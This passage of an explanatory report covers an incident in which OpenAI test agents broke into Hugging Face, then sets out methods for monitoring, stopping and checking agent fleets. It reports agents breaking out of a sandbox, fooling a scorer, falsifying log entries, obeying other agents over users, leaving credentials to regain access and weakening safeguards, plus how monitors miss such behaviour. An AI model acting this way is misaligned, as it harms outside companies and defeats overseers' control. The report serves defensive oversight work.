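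The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this imagined check. METR had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined at the busiest time, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
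| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the agents as motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 as motivated mainly by solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable.

The early reports gave a different motive. In its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and Fortune (2026) also described them as looking for answers. OpenAI's August account still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, although it also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, however,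 METR and Redwood Research told Forlini (2026) that nearly all the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately.

The difference matters in practice because an operator who believes that agents broke in to steal answers will guard the answers more closely, which would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

### Why the agents kept going

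Impossible tasks triggered most of this. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Some of the 198 may still have been solvable. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved using the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. The two figures could both be right if models had obtained some flags in other ways.

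Many of the agents also ran for several days, so one that could not do its task in the permitted way had plenty of time to try other ways. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and those given more reasoning effort were more likely to find and use the message board.

Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It considered whether it was allowed to get around this restriction and decided, "We just need solve. Fine." It then did so, copied the original and received a high reward. In another exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and was also rewarded. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that this kind of probing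 had become more common during one of the training runs used to produce the internal model.

Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply during a training run. OpenAI thinks agents learned this from legitimate exercises that gave them a tool for working together. The internal model had also been in training while the first message board was in use. Rebuilding the shared service in July deleted the agents' messages but could not undo what the model had learned.

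OpenAI says only that the rewards for cheating "may have contributed" to the attack. That caution seems right, because OpenAI has not described training a similar model without those rewards to see whether it behaves better.

OpenAI also found that the agents rarely abandoned a task, even one that looked impossible. It is now expanding training that rewards agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

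### Taking orders from other agents

Many agents took up goals unrelated to their own tasks. One noted, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." In another case, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted that the user had not asked for this, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, with the reasoning "GO authorization arrived!"

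Neither the second agent nor any of the coordinators had authority to give, but agents often deferred to the coordinators as if they were supervisors. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that this deference came from training agents to collaborate, though METR did not investigate this. OpenAI has concluded that its agents are not careful enough about whom they work with.

The message board also let one agent's discovery change what hundreds of others did. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% were taking part in the attack before an agent confirmed a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours over 90% were. Since nearly all the agents were copies of one model, an argument that persuaded one would probably persuade most others. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned,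 "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Agents that refused

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

METR describes one agent that saw what was happening, called it malicious and did not take part. It found more agents that refused to do certain things but otherwise continued. One could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but kept using the stolen credentials. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and proposed this to the group. A second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The objection may have been sincere, but it was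 selective, since both agents were using a computer that the agents had hijacked.

OpenAI takes these exchanges as a sign that some ethical boundaries could remain active. METR puts more weight on how rarely the exchanges changed what agents did, and the participation figures support that view. More than nine in ten of the agents on the board when the attack began took part. About 500 of the board's 1,200 agents did not join, but some of them were active at other times, so they can't all be counted as refusals. Tens of thousands of other agents never found the board and so did not face the choice.

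METR also searched its transcripts for agents that considered warning a person. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to report, since no user was present. Giving agents a way to raise an alarm would be easy and worthwhile, but it might not have been enough here, because even the agents that noticed they had no way to report did not look for one.

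### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had evidence of the problem more than six weeks before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and found agents on the internet that should not have been there. The people who later led the security response did not understand how significant the agents' communication was.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has not explained why. Staff may have dismissed the signs of hacking because the agents were being tested on hacking.

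OpenAI responded more forcefully to the July outage. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given them control. But it treated the incident mainly as a software fault, and after repairing the service it ran the same model on the same impossible tasks. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, an agent had reached an outside website.

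OpenAI then missed the attack itself. It learned of its role on 20 July, nine days after agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them while dealing with an unidentified attacker.

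OpenAI says that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to the early signs. Few people in May would have worried about an agent leaving a note about a missing file. The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because staff knew by then that agents were communicating and moving through a network they should not have been exploring. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

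### Safeguards missing from the test

OpenAI's public products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions for the model to stay within bounds, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. The July test used none of these. OpenAI also monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in this test.

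After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With the standing instructions and agent software from OpenAI's public products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that fairly ordinary measures can make a large difference, even with a model prone to such attempts. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the underlying rates. It also attributes the drop to the ChatGPT setup in one place and the Codex setup in another.

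Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough for a very large fleet. If one agent in 1,000 would start such an attack under the test's conditions, about 30 agents in a fleet of 30,000 would. If the agents acted independently, cutting the rate to one in 100,000 would still leave a 26% chance that at least one started an attack, and others might then follow it.

The purpose of the test explains only some of the missing safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would have made it impossible to measure hacking ability. But monitoring an agent's reasoning does not make the agent less capable, so OpenAI could have run the monitors. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it had already used the incident to improve its monitoring methods, so the attack was easier to detect in this check than it would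 have been in July. The company now requires such monitoring whenever its strongest models use tools in training or tests. It has also introduced new rules for alerts and pauses.

### What the two accounts leave unsettled

OpenAI and METR agree on most of what happened, including that the tasks were impossible, that the agents collaborated and that the effort was pointless. Their accounts appear to conflict on the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found small falsified entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave it. The graders and monitors may use logs other than these transcripts, but neither OpenAI nor METR says so. The entries METR found were obvious tests, and it could not rule out subtler falsifications. OpenAI and METR agree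 that the agents were almost always trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. It did not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate, or how agents later gained control of OpenAI's own systems. On these questions, the public has to rely largely on OpenAI. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR describes the instructions without reproducing them, so outsiders can't check whether any of the wording encouraged the agents to persist whatever the consequences. OpenAI also withheld the size of the agents' budgets, and neither its account nor METR's gives the exact number of agents launched.

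Nobody has explained why the attack slowed down when it did. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. METR thinks an outside process probably ended the runs, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. OpenAI did not yet know an attack was under way, so it does not seem to have ended the runs on purpose. The remaining agents went on to take private data and code until Hugging Face shut them out the next day.

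## Monitoring the fleet and stopping it

OpenAI's staff had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, but a warning only helps if someone has the time and authority to act on it. Researchers who study how people supervise robots estimate how many machines one person can handle, known as the fan-out, with a short formula:

(NT + IT) / IT

NT is neglect time, how long a machine works acceptably while nobody attends to it. IT is interaction time, how long each check takes.

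### How many agents one person can supervise

If an agent can work for 60 minutes between checks and each check takes 3 minutes, one person can supervise (60 + 3) / 3 = 21 agents. A fleet of 10,000 then needs about 476 people on duty at once, or more than 1,400 in three shifts.

That is a best case, because the formula assumes that all the agents have the same neglect time, no two need attention at once, and the supervisor moves from one to the next without delay or rest. If the supervisor needs an extra minute to recall what each agent was doing, the fan-out falls to 16 and the fleet needs 625 people. The formula also treats the agents as unrelated. Supervisors could check all 300 shop agents, find each one asking a supplier a reasonable question, and miss that together they are flooding that supplier with questions.

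Neglect time is hard to estimate. Developers often measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that this length is not the time an agent can safely work unattended. It is usually the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The test tasks are fairly tidy, and many uses need a success rate much higher than 50%. Someone who treated an eight-hour result as eight hours of safe neglect would calculate a fan-out of 161.

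Trial runs give a better estimate if the operator records how long agents work before they do something a supervisor would have stopped. In a large fleet, the earliest failures matter more than the average time to failure. OpenAI's restarted tests had been running for about three hours when an agent reached the internet, although tens of thousands of other agents never found the message board.

### Tired and out-of-practice supervisors

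Fan-out calculations also leave out any decline in the quality of a person's checks over the day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the quality will decline. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Over a longer period they also lose skill, because they do less of the underlying work themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as the machine improves, but they still have to take over in the rare cases that need the most skill.

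Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews other people's studies, and the evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence on skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and few people have supervised agents long enough to show a lasting effect. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes adaptation harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

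Some of their remedies are ordinary good management, such as shifts, breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review as a batch, and that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it.

A more unusual remedy is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose the support company mixes 20 bad refund requests into a week's genuine ones and blocks payment on those 20. If the reviewers catch 14, the company learns that they miss about 30% of such errors, which it couldn't tell from the number of approvals. If most of the misses come late in a shift, it can shorten the shifts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that any such measure can become a target. Reviewers who know their score may get better at spotting planted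 errors than real ones.

### Checking before, during and after the work

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe how a computational biology laboratory supervised agents it was testing on routine research tasks. They distinguish steering, by which they mean only the guidance and limits that people set before an agent starts, from monitoring during the work and auditing after it.

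An audit can reveal that an agent reached a good answer by a bad method. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The team discovered the shortcut only by studying how the agent had worked.

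Such an audit takes time and comes too late to prevent harm. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Monitoring during the work is harder, because the supervisor has to understand the same material while it is still changing. In a task about walking, the laboratory's lead researcher used the fact that a fly's left and right legs alternate. He plotted the movement of both and looked for that pattern. If it was missing, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could still look plausible when every label was off by one video frame, which could happen when an agent moved data between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers.

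The team also debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. With a short prompt, the agent had to make more assumptions, and it did slightly worse in one small experiment. A detailed prompt used more tokens and risked giving away the solution the agent was being tested on. Outside a test, giving away the solution is fine, but someone still has to think of every detail.

The fieldwork covered one laboratory, whose team mostly studied runs after they had finished, so it is little guide to watching thousands of agents live. But Passi and Singh's main recommendation, to show supervisors a few cues they can act on instead of everything the system records, suits a fleet well. For the support agents, a good cue would be the number of tickets marked as solved, shown beside the number of customers who have confirmed it.

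### Signs that appear only across the fleet

Most logs cover one agent at a time, and group behaviour can look harmless in each of them. In May, OpenAI's agents built their first message board using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for the internal software service. They didn't exploit any flaw, and each agent only saved a small file.

Small changes are also easier to see in a total. Suppose agents average one failed login a day each, and one Tuesday the average rises to 1.5. Nobody would notice this in a single log, because two failures in a day are common. Across 10,000 agents, the total rises from about 10,000 to 15,000. If the agents failed independently, chance would typically move the total by only about 100. Copies of one model tend to vary together, so the ordinary swings will be wider. The operator therefore needs a record of normal days for comparison.

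The table lists six things to watch. The examples come from OpenAI's July tests and the weeks before them.

| Sign | What to measure | Example | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Requests to each shared service, in total and per agent | Agents overloaded the software service until it failed | A busy stage of the job |
| New channels | New files, folders and accounts in places that several agents can reach | Agents left notes for one another | An agent saving notes for itself |
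| Sudden agreement | How many agents switch to the same action within an hour | The share of sampled agents taking part in the attack rose from 20% to over 90% within hours | A useful discovery |
| Spending | Money and computing, and which agents use far more than others | Agents given more reasoning effort used the message board more often | Harder tasks |
| Repeated failure | Tasks with many attempts and no success | 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board | A broken tool |
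| Activity outside the mandate | Contact with systems or data the task does not need | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network for ways into other machines | An incomplete list of permitted systems |

Some of these signs come very early. The software service was meant for downloading programs, but an agent had written a file there by 20 April, the date of the first known case in OpenAI's technical report. An alarm on any such file would have gone off nearly twelve weeks before the attack. Staff might well have dismissed it, since one stray file does no damage, but a count of new files would have kept rising.

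Repeated failure may be the most useful sign, because an operator can often check for it before launch. OpenAI could already see from its records that no model had solved those 198 tasks. It could have given the agents working on them less time, or watched those agents more closely than the rest.

Every sign has innocent causes, so two together are more informative than either alone. A jump in solved tickets may be good news, but it probably isn't if customer confirmations don't rise too. The agents should also have no access to the system that produces these counts. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

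### How many alerts are real

A monitor is a person or program that watches agents' activity and raises alerts. Even an accurate one produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a fleet completes 10,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so about one alert in twelve is real. Reviewing all 109 alerts at ten minutes each takes about 18 hours.

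Ranking the alerts helps a lot. If 8 of the 9 real ones are among the 20 the monitor scores as most serious, a reviewer will find those 8 in under three and a half hours. In random order, the first 20 alerts would contain only one or two real ones. Reading a few low-ranked alerts is still worthwhile, to find out what the ranking gets wrong.

The operator can also add a second, more expensive check before alerts reach a person. In the table, this check forwards 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. The last row shows how the original monitor would perform if 700 of the 10,000 runs were harmful.

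| Situation | Real alerts | False alerts | Reviewing time | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful runs, one check | 9 | 100 | 18 hours | 1 |
| 10 harmful runs, two checks | 8 | 10 | 3 hours | 2 |
| 700 harmful runs, one check | 630 | 93 | 120 hours | 70 |

The second check saves 15 hours but misses one more harmful run. That may be acceptable if the harm is a clumsy email, but not if it is a break-in.

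The number of alerts is another sign to watch across the fleet. In the last row there are 723 alerts, compared with the usual 109 or so, and people can tell from that increase that something is wrong without reading them all. The row assumes that the monitor still catches 90% of harmful runs. The monitor may miss all 700 agents if they are doing something it was not designed to recognise.

An operator should also check whether a false-alarm rate is per run or per action. Over 10,000 runs, a rate of 1% per run produces about 100 false alarms, which is manageable. If each run has 40 actions, a rate of 1% per action produces about 4,000, which would take one person four months of working days to review.

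### What automated monitors add

Automated monitors can examine everything a fleet does, at any hour, and pass on the small part that needs human review. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI now does this in stages. Simple programs called classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computation. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events for problems such as data theft or unauthorised access. The most serious findings go to staff immediately.

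The classifiers add roughly 20% to the computing a run needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. At that rate, monitoring a fleet that uses $10,000 of computing would cost another $2,000. That seems worth the money for agents that can spend money or reach other companies' systems, but not for agents that sort photographs.

Written reasoning is valuable evidence because agents often state plainly what they are about to do, as many of OpenAI's did in July. But research by Anthropic and others has found that it does not always reflect a model's real motives. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this risk and said the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. A monitor should therefore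 also examine actions, such as refunds and logins, because they happened regardless of what the agent wrote about them.

Monitors have other limits. One built on the same model as the agents may share their mistakes, and most are best at recognising behaviour that somebody has already thought of. Monitors also help only where they are running, and OpenAI was not running its own on the tests that led to the attack.

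OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. According to the timeline in its technical report, the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so the alert would have come by 04:38 on 10 July, five hours before they found the 14 Hugging Face credentials. That may have been too late for Modal's customer, whose program the agents had taken over on the morning of 9 July. The monitors might give less warning of a different kind of attack, because OpenAI improved them with this one in mind.

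### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has set a 30-minute limit for its monitoring to notify staff after concerning activity comes to light. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes after being paged to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. Staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June. That alert was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause if the company had classed it as severe.

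The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. A security alert came at 12:03, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause at 12:33, 30 minutes after the alert, would have prevented the agents from reading the secrets. But the alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts, and staff might not have put it in the most severe class, in which case the 30-minute limit would not have applied.

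Even an hour can be too long. On 11 July, only 26 minutes after Hugging Face's secrets first leaked, an agent posted working credentials on the message board for others to use. OpenAI is building a system that ends a test if staff do not answer a page promptly, and eventually aims to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

Automatic shutdown needs a very low rate of false alarms. If every alert in the earlier example stopped the fleet, 10,000 runs would cause about 100 needless stops, and staff would soon look for a way to turn the system off. Automatic shutdown is best reserved for events with almost no innocent explanation, such as an agent reaching the internet during a test that forbids it. For less clear alerts, the system could pause only the agent involved while a person investigates.

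### Who may stop or restart a fleet

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations name the people who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or require it to redo its work, and give them time and training to do so. Otherwise the person "in the loop" may get the blame for a failure they had no power to prevent. Naming someone may satisfy a legal duty of oversight on paper, but that person can't act quickly if they are asleep or have to ask a manager first.

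Stopping the fleet should be easier than restarting it, because a mistaken stop usually wastes some time, while a mistaken restart can repeat the harm. One person on duty should be able to stop the fleet alone, but restarting it should require approval from a second person who has seen evidence that the cause of the problem is gone. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July while the people leading its security response did not know how important the agents' message board was. The company now says it will specify who may pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a return to normal.

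Stopping agents is sometimes dangerous too. If they are routing ambulances, for example, the operator needs people or simpler software ready to take over.

### Partial and full stops

OpenAI is developing tools that will let staff halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task, so they can stop one dangerous test without stopping every other experiment.

| Action | When it suits | What can still go wrong |
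|---|---|---|
| Start no new agents | Costs or queues are growing | Running agents carry on as before |
| Let each agent finish its current item | The work is sound but a budget has run out | Any harm continues until the last item ends |
| Pause one group | The fault seems limited to one task, model or tool | Other groups may have the same fault |
| Withdraw logins and network access | Agents are reaching systems they should not | Agents may hold logins the operator does not know about |
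| End every agent | The harm is serious, or nobody knows how far it has spread | Work is left half done, and whatever the agents created remains |

Stopping only some agents is risky when they can pass work to one another. The attack on Hugging Face continued after its most important coordinators had stopped. If the operator does not know how the agents are communicating, it is safer to stop them all and restart the harmless ones later.

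Stopping agents suddenly can leave tasks half finished. Suppose a support agent has paid a refund but has not yet recorded it when the fleet stops. Its replacement sees an unpaid refund and pays again. If 5% of the 500 agents are at that point, 25 customers receive double refunds. The payment system can prevent this by refusing a second refund for the same ticket number. Promises are harder to handle. An agent may have told a customer that a person will decide, but not yet passed the ticket to anyone. The company therefore needs a record, kept outside the agents, of what each one has started and what it has told customers.

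Agents can also leave behind credentials and code that still work after the agents stop. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens for the software service, valid for a year. Ten days later, agents running on a different model in a separate test found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage before they were ended, and used them to regain administrator access.

The clean-up shows how much work it can take to stop a fleet completely. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down six programs that agents had set up, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI also paused training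 of its newest models for two weeks.

An operator can find some of these problems in advance by practising a stop during the trial runs. The operator should measure the time from the order to the last action by any agent, then check for remaining logins, files, scheduled jobs and unfulfilled promises.

### Whether to limit the size of fleets

The simplest way to make a fleet easier to supervise is to make it smaller. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that large swarms of agents "should be outlawed". He thinks people can supervise only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He cites a Google DeepMind paper that takes from Elinor Ostrom's work the idea that ease of monitoring is the most important condition for governing shared resources. The DeepMind researchers hope agents will monitor one another but admit that nobody has worked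 out how, and Davenport would rather rely on people.

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, written before the attack on Hugging Face, takes nearly the opposite view. It agrees that approving every step works badly. Its author found Claude Code's requests hard to understand and soon gave it blanket permission for many commands. But organisations already know how to delegate to people who might make mistakes or pursue their own interests. They give each person only the access the job needs, review proposals before carrying them out, and introduce changes gradually, for example to 1% of users at first. It argues that some of this is easier with agents, because an operator can run each task with a separate copy of the agent in its own sandbox.

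Davenport's figure of ten is reasonable for some work. If each check takes 3 minutes, a fan-out of ten means that each agent can work alone for 27 minutes between checks. That may suit agents that negotiate with suppliers, but the agents in the Navier–Stokes run could work for days with little risk to anyone outside it. Ten agents would have needed up to ten years to do what 10,000 did in 88 hours. Davenport also says that no group of people could keep track of a larger fleet, but under the fan-out formula a large enough group could, at great expense.

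A ban would also have to define a swarm. OpenAI meant its test agents to work alone, so a limit of ten agents per job would have allowed all of those tests. Applying the limit to all the agents a company runs at once would have covered the tests, but it would also stop a large firm from giving eleven employees an assistant each. Small numbers of agents can also cause harm. A single Replit coding agent deleted a user's live database, and two agents kept prices high in some of the pricing experiments.

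The attack did more to weaken Understanding AI's case. The article says that nobody needs to watch an agent closely once it is in a sandbox. A reader replied that this works only if the agent can't break out. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out through previously unknown flaws in a service the sandbox relied on. The comparison with staff also has a weak point, since very few of OpenAI's agents refused to take part and METR found none that warned a person.

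The article also predicts that competition will leave time for review, because building a factory takes months whether or not someone spends a week on the plans. That is true of factories, but agents that work online can act on a decision within seconds. Reviewing proposals first works best when the operator can keep the result from taking effect until the review is over. This was possible with the Navier–Stokes proof, because nobody had to rely on it before the computer check. Many of the article's other suggestions are sound. For example, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work after the July outage, which applies the principle of least access that the article recommends.

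It is probably better to set the size of each fleet according to how well its operator can monitor it. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) offers some theoretical support, using an economic model in which a designer chooses both the number of agents and their rewards. When conditions such as uncertainty or the cost of resources change, the best team size changes but the best rewards do not, even when a supervising agent does the monitoring at a cost. Pairing the best supervisors with the best workers is also optimal in the model, which suggests using the strongest monitors on the most capable agents. Ray's agents are identical and respond to rewards and penalties, and the paper reports no experiments, so an operator can't use it to work out how many agents to run.

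A reviewer who spends six hours a day on alerts, at ten minutes each, can handle 36. If 10,000 runs produce 109 alerts, one reviewer can handle the alerts from about 3,300 runs a day. An operator with one reviewer that wants 10,000 runs a day needs either two more reviewers and a little overtime, or a monitor that raises fewer false alarms. It should also launch fewer agents than its reviewers can handle, so that they have time to spare when the number of alerts jumps.

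## Checking what the fleet has produced

An operator who can check the result properly at the end can supervise less of the work. In the Navier–Stokes run, for example, a wrong turn wasted only computing time, because a computer would check the finished proof. The check has to take little effort compared with doing the job, and it has to cover everything the operator cares about.

Many checks can settle one question but not another. If a shop agent recommends a tariff, the company can recalculate last year's bill at the new rates in a few minutes. That shows whether the tariff would have been cheaper, but not whether the agent missed a better one. A check can also measure the wrong thing, such as how many support tickets were closed rather than how many problems were solved.

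Even a perfect check on the result can't undo harm the agents did while producing it. OpenAI's test agents had worked out how to produce correct flags, and a perfect score would not have shown that they had broken into another company. An operator therefore also needs limits and monitoring wherever agents can affect anything outside their own workspace.

### Five kinds of check

The table lists the checks from hardest to easiest for a wrong result to pass. The order is only a rough guide, since a careful measurement is better than a poor test.

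| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, verified by computer | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the statement is the one people wanted |
| Tests that agents cannot alter | The work is correct in the cases tested | Other cases, and how hard the work will be to maintain |
| Measurement in the world | The result the operator wanted has occurred | Whether it would have occurred anyway, and slower harm |
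| Expert review | A qualified person found no fault | Whatever that person had no time to examine |
| Review by other agents | Another model found no fault | Mistakes that the models share |

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A computer check of the full argument would have caught that error, which a reader can easily miss. But few jobs have a goal precise enough to prove that the result meets it. For ordinary software, someone would first have to write down exactly what the program should do, and the proof would not catch a mistake in that description.

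Tests are more practical for most software, provided the agents can't change them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent trying to finish a job could weaken a failing test in the same way. Hiding some tests from the agents, as Cursor did when its fleets rebuilt SQLite, is also safer, because agents can otherwise write code that handles only the tested cases.

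Measuring real-world results can expose a mistake in the goal. If the shops' bills do not fall, the number of tariffs that passed a test hardly matters. Bills also change with the weather, so the company could switch 100 randomly chosen shops first and compare their bills with those of the other 200.

Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a misleading reply to a customer, but people do not look at much of what agents produce. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes in popular software projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. Of the changes with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by other agents.

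*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI authorship. For changes by contributors it classes as fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. But these contributors' rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, so agents probably explain only part of the gap.

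### When one model reviews another

Agents have time to review everything a fleet produces, and recent models can be good at it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud (2026) in which twelve models reviewed correct and faulty versions of the same hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 9,900 of 10,000 changes were sound, a reviewer would send back between 198 and 5,841 of the sound ones.

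Many operators add another AI reviewer and trust whatever both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether statements were true. They measured false agreement, which is the share of false statements that both models in a pair accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If two reviewers each accept 10% of faulty changes and their errors are unrelated, 1% of the faulty changes get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 4.2%.

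Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families when they read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Yet false agreement was only slightly lower between families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With another way of reading the judgements, it was slightly higher between families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The formula helps to explain why. In the example, switching to an equally good reviewer from another family reduces the 4.2% to 3.3%, while a reviewer that misses half as many faults reduces it to 2.9% even if the correlation stays at 0.36. An operator should therefore choose a second reviewer mainly for its accuracy. The study tested models judging fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model reviews another's work.

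An operator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, the operator could ask each reviewer whether a change blocks all refunds above $30, and separately whether it lets some through. A reviewer that answers yes to both must be wrong on one of them. This only catches reviewers that contradict themselves, so two models that give the same wrong but consistent answers will still look reliable.

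Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. A cheap outside model did no better than the original one. The results also call for caution because Song could not verify all the same-model records.

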